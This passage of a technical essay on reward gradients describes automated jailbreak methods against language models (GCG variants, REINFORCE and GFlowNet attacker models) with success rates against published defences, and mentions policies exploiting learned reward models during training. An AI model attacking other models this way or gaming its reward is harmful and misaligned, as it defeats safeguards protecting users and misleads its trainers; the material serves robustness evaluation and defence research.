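Much of the gain came from the choice of replies. On undefended Llama 3, adding an ordinary random sample to the fixed opening raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%. With a longer opening, the rate was 34%. Keeping a harmful reply once the search had found one raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable reply raised it to 73%. The final test grades only the most probable reply, so including that reply brings the objective closer to what the test measures.

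Geisler and colleagues also tested the effect of the gradient separately from the effect of the rule for choosing among candidates. On 50 requests, they proposed token replacements at random, with the fixed-reply gradient, or with the sampled-reply gradient, then picked the best candidate by either the fixed-reply or the sampled-reply objective. Random replacements chosen by the sampled-reply objective beat standard GCG, which uses a gradient, by a wide margin. Random proposals contain no information about which tokens will help, so all of their success came from testing real prompts against a better objective.

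**For this model, the objective and exact rescoring mattered more than the gradient.** Gradient-guided replacements still beat random ones under either selection rule. But the old fixed-reply gradient was good enough when candidates were selected by the new objective, probably because GCG tests so many different candidates at each step. A search that tested only a few would depend more on the quality of its proposals.

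The new objective requires little extra sampling because the program reuses the same replies for every candidate prompt. At each step, it generates and judges one set of replies, then computes how likely each candidate makes them.

### Attackers that need only the target's replies

If the target's weights are unavailable, an attacker can train a second language model to write the prompts. Let this attacker model have parameters $\phi$ and write prompt $x$ with probability $q_\phi(x)$. The expected harm score is then $\sum_x q_\phi(x)J(x)$, and its gradient is

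$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\phi,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(x)\right].$$

The attack needs only the target's replies, so an API that returns text is enough. It again optimizes a set of weights, which can change smoothly, and the prompts are real text throughout. However, the gradient estimate has the usual noise of the score-function estimator, and the randomness of the target's replies adds more.

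Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with REINFORCE against a small Gemma model and then tested its prompts on ten other models. The attacker succeeded 98% of the time against the Gemma model, but it had learned to write almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked 91% of the time on a Mistral model and never on the other nine.

To get more varied prompts, they trained an attacker with a GFlowNet, a method that aims to sample each prompt with probability proportional to its reward instead of looking for the single best prompt. The reward is

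$$R_{\text{attack}}(x) = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log c(x,y)\right]\right) q_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $c(x,y)$ is a classifier's probability that the exchange is toxic, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the attacker model before training, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the balance between toxicity and natural wording. Training makes the attacker's probability for each prompt match this reward up to a constant, and it can reuse prompts from earlier in the run. In a second stage, the researchers went back to the untrained attacker and taught it to imitate the successful prompts they had collected.

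| Attacker | Success on its own target | Success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| PPO with a reward for novelty | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet with imitation | 85% | 23% to 77% |

REINFORCE was trained with a KL penalty, which should also encourage variety. The formula for the best policy under such a penalty gives each prompt a probability proportional to $q_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$ times an exponential of its toxicity score. The GFlowNet's target distribution is nearly the same, except that it uses the logarithm of the toxicity probability. So a KL-penalised objective doesn't by itself explain the collapse to one prompt. The cause could be a weak penalty or the way REINFORCE trains, which reinforces whatever the attacker already writes most often.

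The diverse prompts also made better training data for defence. A Gemma model trained to refuse them gave toxic replies to less than 4% of new prompts from the same attacker, while models trained on prompts from the other methods did so for 81% to 92%. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of classifier for training and testing, so the success rates may include some of its errors.

In a separate test, an attacker trained on Llama 2 succeeded with 65% of its prompts on GPT-4o, a commercial model whose gradients the researchers could not use.

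### Failed gradient attacks and claims of robustness

An attack that needs a gradient can fail because the gradient is useless, even if the model is easy to attack by other means. In the earlier pass/fail threshold example, every derivative is zero, but 16% of random draws still succeed. A defender who tested such a system only with gradient attacks would conclude that it was secure, even though an attacker could succeed by trying several random draws.

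Before chatbots became common, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper on classifiers that "obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security". In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that variants of simple attacks regularly break published defences. They argue that a convincing test needs an attacker who adapts to the defence and has plenty of computing power.

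They applied this standard to 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, in which text from a third party, such as an email, redirects a model from its user's task. The researchers used gradient attacks, an attacker model trained with GRPO, a search in which a language model rewrites promising prompts, and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences.

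Only one of the reported results compares training by reward with a gradient attack on the same defence. Against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, the trained attacker had a success rate of 98% and the gradient attack 96%. Both rates are too close to 100% to show which method is stronger. For most defences, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best, so the other results don't rank the methods. However, the researchers call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

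The trained attacker reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, the defence that had reduced standard GCG to 2%. GCG's low success rate was therefore a poor measure of robustness, but masked gradients don't fully explain it. Geisler and colleagues reached 23% on the same type of defence while still using the target's gradient, so the gradient contained useful information and the fixed-reply objective caused at least part of GCG's failure. Choosing the fixed reply for the specific model also did better, at 14%. When a gradient attack fails, a defender therefore has to rule out a useless gradient, a bad objective and too small a search before concluding that the model is robust.

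These experiments attacked models released in 2025 or earlier, mostly small open ones, so the success rates can't be applied to the leading models of 2026. White-box attacks have continued to improve. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attack algorithms that succeeded up to 80% of the time on an open safeguard model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

Automated attacks of either kind can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively broke every scenario.

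## What published training runs use

Nearly all language-model developers whose methods are public train with only the reward's value, not its gradient. Lack of access to the gradient is rarely the reason, because developers, unlike many attackers, usually have the weights of both the policy and the grader. In their technical reports, they explain their choice of grader in detail but seldom discuss their choice of gradient estimator.

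### DeepSeek-R1 and its graders

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, using GRPO with 16 replies to each of 32 questions per update. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags. DeepSeek checked answers by matching them against a reference or, for programs, by running them against test cases.

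DeepSeek says it did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million replies, enough for a policy to come across even very rare errors in a grader.

Relying on rules also limited the training data, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The team had also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research ideas developed, the team gave up on them because steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to judge, and policies exploit the reward model.

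The second model, R1, did learn from neural reward models in its final stage. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies and another for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts. The helpfulness model had R1's own architecture with an added layer that outputs a single score, so its derivative with respect to the reply's embeddings exists. DeepSeek's system only ran the reward model forwards on finished replies and gave the scores to GRPO. **R1 is a clear case of a differentiable reward that the trainer treated as a black box.**

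DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them.

### Later open models

*Kimi K2* (2025) trains a trillion-parameter model with a combination of verifiable rewards and the model's judgments of its own replies. The model acts as a critic, ranking its replies by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. The developers keep updating the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, which ties its judgments to an external check. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to text and images together, and *Kimi K3* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the main parts of post-training.

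*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, but drops scalar reward models. For other tasks, the policy judges replies against criteria, and DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy's judging. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores highly robust. However, the policy may become more permissive when it serves as its own judge, a risk that Dash and colleagues described. Its written verdicts are sampled, so they have no derivative, unlike R1's scalar scores.

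DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO, then merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes a reply and learns to match a specialist's probabilities for every next token, so it gets feedback at each token. GRPO gives a single reward per reply. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related method, calls this a weakness because it makes credit hard to assign to particular tokens.

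DeepSeek-V4's training uses a straight-through estimator for rounding the weights to four bits, not for sampled tokens.

Smaller projects make similar choices. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with GRPO. A fast language-model judge grades every reply, and doubtful cases go to GPT-4.1, whose weights aren't public. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models called TRICE to use a Python interpreter and rewards only the final answer. Wu and colleagues analyse seven public reinforcement-learning models, five trained with GRPO and two with related methods.

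| Model | Year | Graders | Algorithm | Reward gradient used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Answer matching, tests, format rules | GRPO | No, the graders have none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | The same, plus a check for mixed languages and two scalar reward models | GRPO | No, though the reward models have one |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Verifiable rewards, the model's own rankings | Carried over from Kimi 1.5, with several sampled replies per problem | None reported |
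| CosyVoice 3 (speech) | 2025 | Neural reward model that reads speech tokens | DiffRO | Yes, through Gumbel-softmax |
| Marco DeepResearch | 2026 | Two language-model judges | GRPO | No |
| TRICE | 2026 | Answer verifier | Policy gradient, one update per batch | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Rules, tests, written verdicts from the policy | GRPO, then distillation | No |

The only exception is a speech model.

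The table is good evidence of what developers do but poor evidence about how well training with the reward model's gradient would work. DeepSeek's stated reasons are about whether to trust a learned grader and don't come from a test of that gradient. The score-function estimator can be used with either a learned grader or a verifier. The rows also aren't independent, since DeepSeek developed GRPO and others adopted it. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training algorithms. Wu and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 among the models trained with verifiable rewards, which identifies the kind of grader but not the estimator.

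### Generating, grading and training separately

There are also practical reasons to prefer the score-function estimator. It lets a developer split each round of training into stages that run on different systems, as DeepSeek does:

1. A generation server samples the replies. It stores none of the intermediate values that a derivative would need, so it can use every available shortcut. R1's server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, and V4's uses the four-bit weights directly.
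2. The graders score the finished text. A reward model runs forwards only. Answer matchers and tests can be slow, so R1's system runs them while the other stages are still working.
3. The training program computes the probability of every token in the reply. Since the whole reply is already known, it can process all the positions in parallel and then run one backward pass.

In R1's system, each neural network leaves the graphics processors' memory when its stage ends, which makes room for the next.

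Soft tokens would link these stages. Each soft token is the input to the next step, so the program has to generate the reply one position at a time while keeping, or later recomputing, the values that the derivative needs. The backward pass is also sequential, because it has to finish with each position before it can compute the full gradient at the one before. R1-Zero's replies could run to 32,768 tokens for most of its training, 512 times the limit in Nel's experiment, where GRADE already took twice as long as REINFORCE.

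The effect on memory is less obvious. Score-function training also needs the policy's intermediate values for the whole reply during its backward pass, so the memory for those values need not grow much. But the soft tokens are large. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a reply of 32,768 soft tokens contains 3.3 billion weights, which take up 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Keeping only 256 candidates per position, as Nel did, cuts this to about 17 megabytes. DeepSeek faced a similar problem in distillation. Storing every specialist's score for every token would have taken too much space, so it stored the output of each specialist's last hidden layer and recomputed the scores when it needed them.

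Pathwise gradients require backpropagating through the reward model as well as the policy, and R1's reward model was as large as its policy. A program could differentiate the reward model first, save the gradient with respect to the reply's embeddings, and unload the reward model before differentiating the policy. It would still need memory for the reward model's intermediate values, and the backward pass through the reward model would take roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

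These objections apply less to the straight-through estimator. It uses real tokens in the forward pass, so an ordinary server can generate the reply. If the server records its random draws, the training program can then compute the soft weights in parallel. The backward pass must still go position by position unless the trainer ignores each token's effect on later tokens, and ignoring that effect adds another bias.

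Separate generation causes problems because the score-function estimator requires replies sampled from the policy being updated. Suppose a policy writes 100-token and 1,000-token replies equally often, and each token carries a 0.1% risk that the server is interrupted. A short reply finishes uninterrupted 90% of the time and a long one 37% of the time. If the server discards each interrupted reply and starts a new one, 71% of the finished replies will be short, and training will favour short replies for no good reason. V4's server therefore logs each token as it is generated and resumes from the log after an interruption.

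The generation and training programs can also assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. Cheng and colleagues found that this mismatch was about five times as large in a model they had fine-tuned for too long, and reinforcement learning from that model eventually collapsed. Training also collapsed when they made four updates from each batch of replies, but remained stable with one. Results improved further when the training program reused the generation program's choice of which parts of the network process each token.

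### Tools in the middle of a reply

Many recent models can run code or search the web before they answer. The model writes a command, a separate program executes it, and the output joins the text the model reads next. DeepSeek's platform for this runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once.

The score-function estimator needs no change. Let $a_\tau$ be what the policy writes in turn $\tau$, $s_\tau$ everything before it, including the state of the tool, and $o_\tau$ the tool's output. The log-probability of the whole exchange is

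$$\sum_\tau \log\pi_\theta(a_\tau\mid s_\tau) + \sum_\tau \log P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau,a_\tau).$$

The second sum describes the tool and doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and training doesn't require knowing how the tool works. In practice, the program includes the tool's output in the text that the policy reads but leaves those tokens out of the gradient.

The pathwise estimator needs the derivative of the tool's output with respect to the command, but a Python interpreter can't run a line that is 60% a plus sign and 40% a minus sign. If the policy sends real code, the output changes only in jumps. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model's flawed reasoning led to 2420/32, or 75.625. The answer had to be a whole number, so the fraction should have been a warning, but the code rounded it down to 75 and the model gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 88. Even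 if 2420 were treated as a continuous quantity, the derivative of the rounded result with respect to it would be zero.

Some of the derivative would survive because the policy also reads its own earlier text directly. The path through the tool's output would be lost, and that output is the reason for calling the tool. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 29 tool calls per problem, so this path would break many times in one reply.

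A training run can still compute some exact derivatives when the model uses tools. VeriFree differentiates the probability of the correct answer while treating the preceding reasoning as fixed text, which can include a tool's output. A trainer could also build a differentiable approximation of a tool, but the approximation's errors would enter the gradient.

### Variance and the pretrained start

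The main drawback of the score-function estimator is its high variance. Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that this is less of a problem for language models than for classical reinforcement learning, which usually starts from a random policy. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. They concluded that PPO's extra methods for reducing variance were largely unnecessary for learning from human preferences, and that REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline performed better than PPO in their tests.

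The effect is easy to calculate when every possible token has its own logit. The variances of the score's components at one position then add up to $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. This is almost exactly 1 for a uniformly random choice among 100,000 tokens, but only about 0.02 if one token has a probability of 0.99. If a thousand-token reply has 900 such near-certain tokens and 100 even choices between two tokens, the variances for the whole reply add up to about 68, compared with about 1,000 for uniformly random text.

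This helps only if the near-certain tokens are the right ones. If the policy gives a necessary token a probability of 0.01, the estimate is as noisy as in the earlier example of a rare success.

Pretraining also makes correct answers common enough to learn from. A model that wrote random text would almost never produce one. R1-Zero started with 15.6% accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and reached 77.9%. If every problem had a 15.6% chance of success, the noise in a gradient estimate from one reply without a baseline would be 2.3 times the gradient, and averaging 16 replies would reduce that to 0.6.

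*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO when its setting $\lambda$ had the common value of 0.95, and nearly as well when $\lambda$ was 1. This setting controls how far PPO relies on a second network's predictions of the final reward. At $\lambda=1$, PPO uses the actual reward and the predictions serve only as a baseline, which gives more variance and less bias. At 0.95, the direct effect of the final reward on a token 100 places earlier shrinks to 0.6% of its full size, so the token's training signal depends almost entirely on the predictions. DeepSeek adds that these predictions are unreliable in long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it has written. The second network also takes memory and computation, which was DeepSeek's other reason for choosing GRPO.

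The variance is still not negligible. R1-Zero averaged over 512 replies for every update, which is practical partly because generation runs on a separate, efficient system. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the weights of separately trained models in nearly perpendicular directions, and they suspect that randomness in training is one cause. The models in one of their two pairs were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

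DeepSeek-V4 computes the divergence between the student and the specialist by averaging over the whole vocabulary. Earlier distillation methods estimated it from the one token the student had sampled, which DeepSeek-V4 reports gives high-variance gradients and often makes training unstable. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the specialist gives each 0.5. The correct update to the first token's logit is −0.198. The sampled estimate is −0.059 nine times in ten and −1.449 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.417, about twice the size of the update. The full average gives −0.198 every time, and it needs only the specialist's probabilities, not its derivative.
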